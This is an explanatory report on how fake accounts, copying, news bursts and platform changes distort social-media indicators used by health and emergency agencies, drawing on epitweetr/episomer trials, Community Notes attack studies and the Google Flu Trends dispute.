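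The software then recalculates a and b for each source. Ann's are now 0.55 and 0.43, so her reports still raise the odds that a claim is true. Dan's are 0.26 and 0.44, so his reports now lower them. By the fourth round, the software puts the probability of the gas leak at 83% and the burst dam at 1%. One person reported each, so a simple count of reports would have ranked them equally. Ann's report counts for more because Ben and Cara backed her other claims.

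But the method gives more weight to accounts that agree with each other, and Dan can create agreement by opening more accounts. If he opens three more and each repeats his two claims, he controls four of the seven accounts. The burst dam then starts at 87% and the closed bridge at 57%. In the second round they reach 99.9% and 10%, and by the third all four true claims are below 0.1%. A simple count would at least have kept the bridge's two reports, whereas truth discovery rates Dan's claims as nearly certain and the honest witnesses as unreliable.

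Wang and colleagues assumed that sources do not copy one another, though they acknowledged that real sources do. In their main field test, they collected more than 600,000 tweets from New York during Hurricane Irene in 2011, removed the retweets and grouped similar tweets into claims. They then took the most credible tweet of each hour and found that these tweets covered all ten of the media-reported events they were looking for.

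This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The top tweets covered about a week, so there were well over 100 in which to find ten events, and the researchers did not report how many of the others were false. Several matching tweets were news headlines, which an agency could have read in the news. The test also did not include anyone trying to deceive the method.

The method can also fail when there are too many sources. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), an experimental comparison, notes that with a very large number of them, the probabilities shrink towards zero and the calculation ends up dividing zero by zero.

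### Five witnesses or one

The value of independence is easy to calculate. Suppose that before anyone posts, the odds that a particular house has collapsed are 1 to 99, or 1%. Suppose also that a report is three times as likely if the house has collapsed as if it has not, so each independent report triples the odds:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, so the odds are 243 to 99, or about 71%

Five independent reports raise the chance that the house has collapsed from 1% to 3%, 8%, 21%, 45% and 71% in turn. If one operator wrote all five, the last four add no evidence, so the odds are 3 to 99, or about 3%. If that operator would have posted whether or not the house had collapsed, the first report adds no evidence either, and the chance stays at 1%.

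A system that wrongly treats reports as independent will therefore greatly overestimate the chance that they are true. Wrongly merging independent reports causes an equally large underestimate. If five neighbours paste the same appeal because they can all see the house, a system that merges their posts will put the chance at 3% when it should be 71%.

Wang and colleagues suggested deleting copies, or grouping sources that depend on one another and treating each group as one source. These groups are hard to find. A shared mistake is one sign of copying, but using it requires knowing which answers are wrong. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026), which combines answers from AI models, finds that this sign becomes less useful when the copies are in the majority, because their errors then look like the truth. Its method instead groups sources by their origin or by how often their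 answers coincide, without using the current estimate of the truth, and counts each group as roughly one vote. Grouping by origin is difficult on social media because operators of fake accounts hide where their posts come from.

Another approach changes how sources are scored. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) tested four sources that contradicted every claim. Scoring by agreement with the majority rewarded them, but a peer-prediction rule, based on informative agreement, gave them scores near zero. Contradicting everything is a crude strategy, though, and four accounts that agreed on a specific lie about each claim would probably be harder to catch.

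### Attackers who earn trust first

Dan's extra accounts did nothing but lie. A cleverer attacker tells the truth whenever a lie would achieve little.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested a system that gave people more weight the closer their scores usually were to the combined result. They used a dataset in which 38 people had scored the emotion in short texts from −100 to 100, and added four fake workers, about 10% of the total. The fakes gave ordinary scores to texts they had little chance of shifting, and used the weight this earned them to shift the results for other texts. The average squared error rose to 93.69, which means the typical shift was about 10 points.

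When 20% of the workers were fake, the fakes received higher weights than the genuine workers. An analyst who removed the least trusted sources would therefore have removed honest people first. The attacker in these tests knew the weighting method and every genuine score. It did less damage when it could see only some of the scores. Attackers can get much of this information from public posts.

Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first sorts the workers by the value they gave, divides them into four or five groups, calculates a weighted average within each group and takes the median of those averages. This helped, but with 30% fake workers the squared error on a set of temperature forecasts was still 14.57, equivalent to nearly 4 degrees. The second removes the workers who influence the results most. It did better, but a real agency would not know how many workers are fake,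 which the method requires. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) adds that the weighting method in these examples has some protection against a single fake source but none against a group of them working together.

Community Notes, a live system on X, faces a similar problem. It lets users write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, which is harder to fake than a large number of votes. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack using X's public data. The fake accounts first rated other notes so that they seemed to hold opposing views, and then all supported the same one. Fewer than ten such ratings per note could have lifted up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the main threshold for publication, or 7.0% if the accounts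 kept to the range of views that the simulated fakes had imitated. The estimated cost was $30.50 per note, nearly all of it for phone plans to verify ten accounts. The simulation left out several of X's other safeguards, which would make repeated attacks more expensive.

Filters that remove bad raters can fail suddenly. Community Notes excludes people whose ratings too often differ from the final decisions. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this filter in simulations. It worked well when there were few bad raters, but broke down when about 12% of raters always misrated helpful notes. By then, the bad raters had changed the decisions that the filter used to judge everyone. When bad raters coordinated against notes from one side only, about 20% of raters were enough to block every helpful note from that side, while the other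 side's notes were unaffected.

Better weighting can make such attacks harder. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes a method that gives more influence to raters whose ratings follow a note's estimated quality, after adjusting for the raters' politics. The method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy and reduced the effect of simulated attacks. But it estimates each rater's reliability from the ratings themselves, so an attacker who rated honestly for a few months could presumably gain influence.

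### Why counting accounts does not count people

These methods all assume that an attacker controls a limited share of the sources, but a system open to strangers can't rely on that. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a trusted authority to check identities, one party can present many identities, except under conditions that large systems can't realistically meet.

He considers ways a system could check that two strangers are different people. It could set each of them a task that takes effort, such as a computing puzzle. But someone with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as 50 people. The system would also have to test everyone at the same moment, or one attacker could solve the puzzles one after another and collect a new identity each time. Alternatively, existing members could vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs five members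 to vouch for them, an attacker who gets five fake accounts accepted can then admit as many more as they like.

Douceur wrote about networks of computers that share files and other tasks, but his argument also applies to social media accounts. A phone number is a weak identity check, with the phone company as the authority. Verifying an X account costs only about ten cents, so a thousand accounts that agree may all belong to one person with a small budget. Bot classifiers can make fake accounts more expensive, but Furutani, Shibahara and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpreting Graph-based Sybil Detection Methods as Low-Pass Filtering* that attackers can easily imitate the behaviour of genuine users.

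*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks. The authority still has to make sure that nobody gets two certificates. Other ways of controlling who joins often cause inconvenience or require an invitation, according to *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023). People who need rescue can't wait for an invitation before they post.

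### Medians and trimmed means

Some averages resist extreme values without needing to know who sent them. The median is the middle value. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose eight residents report the depth of water in their street as 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 35, 40 and 45 centimetres, and someone adds fabricated reports of 300:

| Fabricated reports | Share of all reports | Mean (cm) | Mean after trimming 20% from each end (cm) | Median (cm) |
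|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 32.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 86 | 36 | 35 |
| 3 | 27% | 105 | 74 | 35 |
| 9 | 53% | 174 | 180 | 300 |

Two fabricated reports badly distort the ordinary mean but hardly affect the trimmed mean or the median. The trimmed mean fails once the fabricated share exceeds the 20% that it drops from the top, and the median fails once half the reports are fabricated. Beyond that point the median is the worst of the three, because it equals the attacker's number.

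These limits apply to reports, not people. Douceur points out that if a system can tolerate a fraction f of fake identities, and each attacker can create g of them, it can tolerate only a fraction f/g of dishonest participants. For example, a trimmed mean that tolerates 20% bad reports can tolerate only 2% dishonest participants if each of them runs ten accounts.

Robust averages also discard extreme reports that are true. If the riverbank gives way behind one house, the resident who reports three metres of water may be the person most in need of help. Robust averages don't help a system like episomer, which counts posts. Each fabricated post about measles adds one to the total, as a real one does, so there is no extreme value to trim.

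### Raising the price of a false signal

An agency can limit how much each account counts. For episomer, counting each account once a day would be an obvious improvement, because it would take almost no effort and would stop a lone enthusiast from setting off an alert. It would do much less against a determined attacker. The quiet measles topic that needed 11 posts would now need 11 accounts, and verifying them would cost about $1.10 in total at X's average price.

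A list of trusted users makes forgery much harder, because an attacker has to get onto the list or take over an account already on it. Episomer uses its list of important users only to inform the analyst, but an agency could require at least one post from a user on such a list before raising an alert. Someone would then have to maintain the list in every country and language, and check whether its members had seen an event themselves or were repeating a rumour.

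Past accuracy could help an agency choose its sources. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a defence in which companies that pay people for small online tasks test them with questions whose answers are already known. An agency can't set questions for strangers on Bluesky, but it could compare an account's old posts with events that officials later confirmed. It would have to give little credit for repeating the news, or an attacker could build a perfect record by copying headlines.

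An agency can go further by using a fixed panel. It recruits people before a crisis, checks that they exist and asks them all the same questions, so new fake accounts have no effect. X has added a related safeguard to Community Notes. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings that it asked contributors to give, and holds the note back if this score differs too much from the original. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X asked a random 1% of users, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost of an attack from about $30 to about $3,000.

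Panels suit nowcasts and measures of opinion, where a sample can represent the whole population, but they are poor at detecting rare events. If 20 people in a city of a million catch a new disease, a random panel of 2,000 residents has only about a 4% chance of including any of them. Recruiting and keeping a panel also takes money and time, which offsets some of the savings that attracted agencies to public posts.

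Corroboration uses evidence that does not come from accounts, so it avoids the question of who owns them. Five copied posts leave the odds that a house has collapsed at 3 to 99, or about 3%, and another hundred copies would not change them. If a separate source then provides evidence that is 50 times as likely if the house has collapsed than if it has not, the odds rise to 150 to 99, or about 60%.

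| Source | What it can confirm | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | More patients with particular symptoms | Delay, and people who stay at home |
| Wastewater | An infection in the area a sewer serves | Needs a test for that infection, and cannot identify patients |
| Seismometers | An earthquake's time, place and strength | Cannot show who is trapped |
| Satellites | Flooded land, fires and some building damage | Wait for an image, and cloud for ordinary cameras |
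| Emergency calls | A person asking for help at an address | Hoax calls, jammed lines and broken networks |

None of these sources covers every case, and some are less independent of social media than they look. After the lion hoax in Kumamoto, frightened residents rang the zoo. A false report of an outbreak could likewise lead worried people to visit clinics or call ambulances, and an analyst might take the extra visits and calls as confirmation of the posts that caused them. Laboratory results, such as tests for measles virus in sewage, would help to distinguish a real outbreak from a rumour, because public alarm doesn't affect whether the virus is present.

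### The cost of ignoring strangers

The main objection to trusted lists is that they remove much of what made posts useful. Health agencies already have ways to hear from hospitals and well-known experts. Posts add reports from people nobody had thought to ask, such as the parent in Lyon or a resident who sees a bridge wash away. A list made in advance will also tend to favour capital cities, widely spoken languages and people who post often, and a disaster in a district with no trusted users would not show up on the map.

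Truth discovery does not avoid this problem. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that such methods may be unable to judge sources that make only one or two claims. Most witnesses to an emergency are sources of this kind, so the software must give them some starting weight. If that weight is low, a genuine first report will be overlooked, but a high weight makes new fake accounts worth buying. Community Notes treats new raters as politically neutral until it has seen enough of their ratings, and Goyal and colleagues point out that raters who appear neutral affect a note's score most.

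An agency can reduce the conflict by requiring less evidence to investigate a report than to believe it. Unknown accounts can prompt a check, but only known people or independent evidence can change a published figure. ECDC's procedure already works roughly like this, since a post can lead to a telephone call but not directly to an announcement. Staff could still be flooded with false leads, so the agency also needs limits per account and software that groups copies. With this approach, the agency can still pick up a report from someone like the parent in Lyon. A 3% chance that a family is trapped justifies ringing the neighbours, even though it is too low to count the family among the missing.

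## How far can agencies rely on these indicators?

If unknown accounts can prompt a check but not an announcement, agencies depend heavily on the people who do the checking. ECDC tested reviewers' work in autumn 2020 with epitweetr, the Twitter tool that preceded episomer, in what is still the best documented trial of human review in the field.

### From 11,313 alerts to 334 events

Between 19 October and 30 November 2020, epitweetr tracked 70 topics, mainly infectious diseases, and raised 11,313 alerts on working days. That is about 365 a day, far too many to investigate. Staff looked at each alert's topic, place, number of tweets and most common words, and followed up only the 448 (about 14 a day) that seemed to fit ECDC's criteria for a health threat. Espinosa, Wijermans and colleagues (2022) report in *Epitweetr* that 334 of the 448 proved to be events, meaning that an official source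 had provided or confirmed the information.

The positive predictive value was therefore 3.0% for the alerts the software issued and 74.6% for those that staff followed up. Most of that difference came from people reading a few words and numbers. Slides from ESCAIDE, a European epidemiology conference, include an example of what they read, in which the words "due", "goose", "hospital" and "retweet" had each appeared 65 times. This suggests that many tweets repeated the same text. An officer could search Twitter for those words and read the message.

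Of the 448 alerts that staff followed up, 49 rested on a single tweet, and 24 of these were real. Ignoring the single-tweet alerts would have saved 49 checks but missed 7% of the confirmed events, so checking them is worthwhile for an agency that has the time.

Over the same weeks, staff also monitored Twitter by hand, reading the posts of selected accounts:

| | Manual monitoring | Epitweetr with staff checks |
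|---|---|---|
| Reports followed up | 273 | 448 |
| Confirmed as events | 269 | 334 |
| Share of all 454 confirmed events | 59% | 74% |

Manual monitoring produced hardly any false leads because staff followed accounts that ECDC already trusted. Staff missed 185 events that epitweetr detected, but found 120 that it missed. Epitweetr did worse on COVID-19 because the subject was so widely discussed that its general query could not pick out particular events.

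When both methods found the same event, staff confirmed it a median of 48.6 hours sooner through epitweetr. That median comes from only 16 different events. The two methods had 149 events in common before the researchers merged repeats, such as one hantavirus case that the software had listed under Argentina, South America and America. The 334 events must include many repeats too. The researchers also compared epitweetr with reading Twitter by hand, so the result doesn't show how much time epitweetr saved over news reports or calls from national authorities.

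The trial did not test deliberate manipulation. Nobody planted fabricated tweets, and the paper doesn't report whether deception caused any of the 114 false leads. Staff did not investigate the other 10,865 alerts, so some could have come from coordinated accounts and others from real outbreaks.

Suppose an attacker had caused ten extra alerts each working day that were convincing enough for staff to follow up. Over the 31 days, staff would have checked 758 alerts instead of 448, and the share that were real would have fallen from 75% to 44%. Even if staff had caught every fake, they would have spent two thirds more time on checking.

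### Errors that need no attacker

Epitweetr made large errors in locating tweets even when no one was trying to manipulate it. Espinosa and colleagues took 1,200 tweets from four days in September 2020 and compared the software's choice of country with their own. They matched for 361 tweets, or 30.1%. The software often failed to connect "Trump" with the United States, missed some country names, such as Venezuela, and mistook the word "real" for Ciudad Real in Spain. Correcting the errors involving well-known places would have raised accuracy to 52.4%. In 2021, ECDC developed a new version that could learn from users' corrections.

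To do as much damage to a perfectly accurate map as these software errors do, a spammer would have to add more than two misplaced posts for each genuine one. But software that mistakes "real" for a Spanish town does so every day, so the misplaced posts become part of the expected level. A spammer, by contrast, can choose a day and a place and publish many fabricated posts together.

News coverage is harder to allow for because it also comes in bursts. Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013), in *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, ran a flu monitor throughout the 2012–13 season. On 3 December 2012, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a press release about flu, and the number of tweets containing flu keywords jumped, although the number of infections did not. The tweet count jumped again in April, after a press conference about bird flu in China.

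To correct this, the researchers used a series of classifiers to keep only tweets reporting an actual infection. News coverage barely affected the filtered counts. Their correlation with clinic data was 0.93, compared with 0.75 for keyword counts. In the 13 weeks when flu levels changed most, the filtered counts moved in the right direction 85% of the time and the keyword counts 46%. New York City's health department ran a separate blind test and found a correlation of 0.88.

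Such a filter would do little against someone who falsely tweets "I have the flu". The monitor found 4,800 infection tweets from New York City in eight months, an average of about 140 a week. Adding 140 fabricated tweets to the data collected in an average week would have doubled the city's estimate for that week. An attacker might have had to post more than 140, since the researchers received only a sample of tweets, but this would still have been possible.

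Even if an agency filters out fake accounts and news chatter, its data still come mostly from people who post. Broniatowski and colleagues acknowledged that the elderly and young children, who are most at risk from flu, were underrepresented on Twitter. They thought this might matter little for general trends, and the close match with clinic data supports that view. The gap would matter more for an illness confined to nursing homes.

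### Google Flu Trends and the dispute in *Science*

The best-known failure of an online disease indicator came from changes in the platform itself. In the 2012–13 season, Google Flu Trends, which estimated current flu levels from search queries, put the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness at more than double the CDC's figure. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues note in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that it had also been too high the season before. Between August 2011 and September 2013, it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Three-week-old CDC figures were a better guide to current flu levels than Google's estimates.

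Some of Google Flu Trends' errors came from how Google's engineers built it. They compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points from the CDC, so some terms were bound to match by chance or because they also peaked in winter. Searches about high school basketball matched because of their winter peak, and the engineers removed them by hand. The first version then missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

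Lazer's group thought Google's changes to its search engine were a more likely cause of the later errors than alarming news coverage, which many people blamed. News coverage might explain one winter of overestimates, but hardly two years of them. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in early 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could increase flu searches even if flu cases didn't rise. The group saw no sign of deliberate manipulation.

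In July 2014, Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze defended Twitter as a source in a letter to *Science*, which published it with a reply from Lazer's group. Broniatowski's group wrote in a later paper that Twitter data was open, public and easy to use, whereas Google's data and methods were proprietary. Other researchers could therefore test and improve a Twitter monitor. The group's own monitor had also done well in the season when Google's had done worst.

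In their *Response* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues agreed that other projects need not share Google's faults, and one of the four was himself using Twitter to track flu. But they doubted that tweets could represent the whole US population, since the platform's users and their habits were changing quickly. They also pointed to "armies of bots ready to produce content for the highest bidder". They gave little weight to a good match with past flu data, because other researchers had found that even tweets about zombies were moderately indicative of flu.

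The later paper, *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting*, by Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski, gives results that bear on both positions. The researchers estimated each week's flu level using only the CDC figures that were available at the time, which the agency often revised afterwards. The table shows the average error over three seasons:

| Data used | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
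| Earlier CDC reports | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Twitter alone | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| CDC reports and Twitter | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CDC reports and Google Flu Trends | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Twitter alone did worse than the CDC's old figures in every season, which supports Lazer's group. Adding Twitter to those figures reduced the error in every season, by 29.6% overall, which supports the letter. The reduction was only 6% when the researchers used the CDC's final, revised figures instead. Much of the tweets' value therefore came from correcting for errors in the first official reports, and an agency working in real time needs that correction.

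Adding Google's estimates made the 2012–13 result much worse. Lazer's group had found that Google's estimates helped when combined with older CDC data, but the two teams used different official figures and assumed different delays. Both teams agreed that an online source should supplement clinic data, not replace it. Some officials already worked that way. *When Google got flu wrong*, a 2013 news report in *Nature*, reports that the head of US flu surveillance looked at Google Flu Trends "all the time", alongside other sources.

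Neither team tested what would happen if bots posted invented flu reports. The bots described in the *Response* were a reason for caution, but nobody had shown that they distorted a flu estimate.

### After free access to X ended

The openness that Broniatowski's team valued did not last. In February 2023, Twitter announced an end to free access for outside software, including researchers' tools. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2023), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, reports that epitweetr collected its last tweet on 19 April 2023. ECDC deleted the tweets it still held and kept only anonymous totals. Its staff kept reading selected accounts by hand, but episomer did not appear until March 2026.

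The change also made fake accounts harder to spot. Epitweetr had stored each account's creation date, follower count and verification status. *Wellness Influencer Responses to COVID-19 Vaccines on Social Media* reports that when free access ended, a research team could no longer look up profiles, followers or full posting histories, and had to work from a random 10% sample of tweets. The team had planned to check for bots with Botometer.

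Researchers have tried other ways to collect posts. *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight*, which presents a Bluesky dataset, notes that programs that copy posts from web pages often break a platform's rules and stop working when the site changes. Collecting posts through a search engine is cheaper but favours popular users, so it would probably miss a parent in Lyon with forty followers.

Bluesky's search service is free, and ECDC's documentation gives a limit of 3,000 requests every five minutes, with up to 100 posts each. In theory, episomer could fetch 300,000 posts in five minutes, twice what ECDC expects to collect in a month. Twitter allowed epitweetr at most 450 requests every 15 minutes. The limit on coverage now is how much people write about disease on Bluesky. It is also unclear whether the search returns every matching post, because Bluesky's documentation doesn't cover this.

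Bluesky has fewer posts than X, which makes an indicator based on it easier to distort, and more of the engagement that the NATO-accredited centre bought remained on Bluesky than on X. But Bluesky's smaller audience should attract fewer people who post for money or influence. Moving from X to Bluesky may therefore have reduced accidental contamination while making a deliberate attack cheaper, though nobody seems to have measured either effect.

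Agencies should be careful about applying the 2020 results to episomer. Its documentation refers readers to the epitweetr paper for the methods, and no similar trial on Bluesky appears to have been published. The share of false leads could be higher or lower now, and the 48.6 hours may no longer apply.

### What agencies do now

ECDC monitors social media in three ways, according to its *Information on social media monitoring for epidemic intelligence purposes*. It searches posts by keyword with episomer, reads selected accounts directly, and follows others through Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a WHO system. WHO launched a new version with AI features in October 2025 and says more than 110 countries use the system. EIOS draws on websites, social media and other public sources, and WHO (2025) describes the results as material that authorities "can then verify and assess".

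The rules for reading accounts directly are more specific. ECDC's *Internal Procedure on Manual Monitoring of Social Media for Epidemic Intelligence* covers about 100 accounts on X and 40 on Facebook. Staff must use an official source, such as a health ministry's website or ECDC's contact in the country, to confirm anything from journalists and independent experts. Posts from official accounts count as already confirmed.

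That exception is a weak point, because someone who took over a ministry's account could report a false outbreak in the ministry's name. ECDC limits the risk by looking for another official source before using the information further, and it relies on the post alone only in rare cases when no other source exists. A duty team of two experts also shares its findings with colleagues at a daily meeting.

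Neither this procedure nor the one for episomer includes a step for identifying fake accounts. Staff check the claim instead, which is reasonable given how unreliable bot detectors are. This works as long as officials know the truth and are willing to tell it. If a health ministry hasn't yet noticed an outbreak, or wants to hide it, staff may be unable to confirm a genuine post. ECDC's staff would do better to keep such a report open for a few days than to record it as false.

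Emergency managers have much less time to check a report than ECDC, which can wait a day for an answer from Lyon, because someone may be trapped under a collapsed house. NICT's software therefore shows officials disputed requests with a warning mark and leaves the decision to them. The Japanese prefectures that began working together against false disaster reports in September 2026 may benefit more from quickly sharing confirmed hoaxes than from a joint bot detector, since copies of one invented plea can appear under many accounts.

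### A wasted trip or an unanswered call

How sure an official needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that leaving a trapped person without help is 99 times as bad as sending a crew to an empty house. The lowest chance of a genuine call that justifies sending a crew is then:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed call) = 1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 1%

The ratio is only an illustration, but any plausible ratio gives a low threshold, so a filter that discards every request with less than an even chance of being real would be far too strict.

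The calculation applies only when a crew is free. After a large earthquake there may be more calls than crews, and a crew sent to an empty house could have been digging someone out elsewhere. A false alarm can then do as much harm as a missed call. Officials have to compare the requests and send crews where the danger seems greatest and the report most credible.

Agencies should not rely on a warning mark alone either. After the Noto earthquake, deleting every rescue request that NICT's software had marked would have removed 150 requests from Wajima that nobody had shown to be false. Before a crew leaves, someone can sort many real requests from false ones with simple checks, such as looking up the address, replying to the writer, or asking a neighbour or the nearest shelter. A lack of reply is weak evidence of a hoax, because the earthquake may have cut off the writer's phone.

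A false disease alert does more harm once it becomes public. Investigating one takes staff time, but announcing an outbreak that doesn't exist could fill clinics with worried people and make the next warning less believable.

### What each use needs before anyone acts

Posts are most dependable as leads for staff to check. A fake then takes up some staff time, and in the 2020 trial staff confirmed three quarters of the leads they chose to follow. The agency needs contacts who can answer quickly and do not rely on the same posts, and enough staff to handle a sudden rise in alerts. If staff record why each lead proved false, they can see when the share of fakes starts to grow.

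A nowcast can use posts as one input if they have already improved its estimates over several seasons. Tests of that improvement should use the official figures that were available at the time, as Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski did, because using later revisions makes the comparison unrealistic. Each week, staff should also calculate the estimate without the posts. If the two estimates suddenly diverge, staff need to read a sample of the posts before ordering vaccine or opening hospital beds. The cause might be a new wave of flu that clinics haven't reported yet, a change on the platform, or a few hundred fake posts reporting fevers.

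Using posts to guide rescuers carries more risk, but it can save a life. A dispatcher should have a specific place and some sign that the report is not a copy, and should look for a second source while a crew gets ready. If a crew is free and nothing contradicts the report, the crew should go without waiting for certainty. Officials should never use a map of requests to decide where help is *not* needed, since people in the worst-hit district may have no power or signal and so be unable to post.

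Posts are least reliable as a measure of public opinion, because there is no later official figure against which to correct a distorted result. A review of 86 studies that monitored talk about vaccination, summarised by The Communication Initiative, found that 15 of them treated online discussion as a good proxy for confidence in vaccines, which is a large assumption even without bots. Filtering out bots may not make the data reliable either. The bot filter in *Food Access in New York City During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of tweets about people's difficulty in getting food, may have excluded some of the people who were going hungry.

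Before changing a policy, an agency needs a survey that reaches people who don't post. *Linking Opinions Shared on Social Media About COVID-19 Public Health Measures* used repeated surveys of this kind in Canada to compare the opinions people shared on Twitter with whether they followed the measures. Posts can still help an agency write the questions. If many accounts claim that a vaccine causes infertility, the agency can ask survey respondents whether they believe it, and the answers will be useful even if one operator wrote every post.
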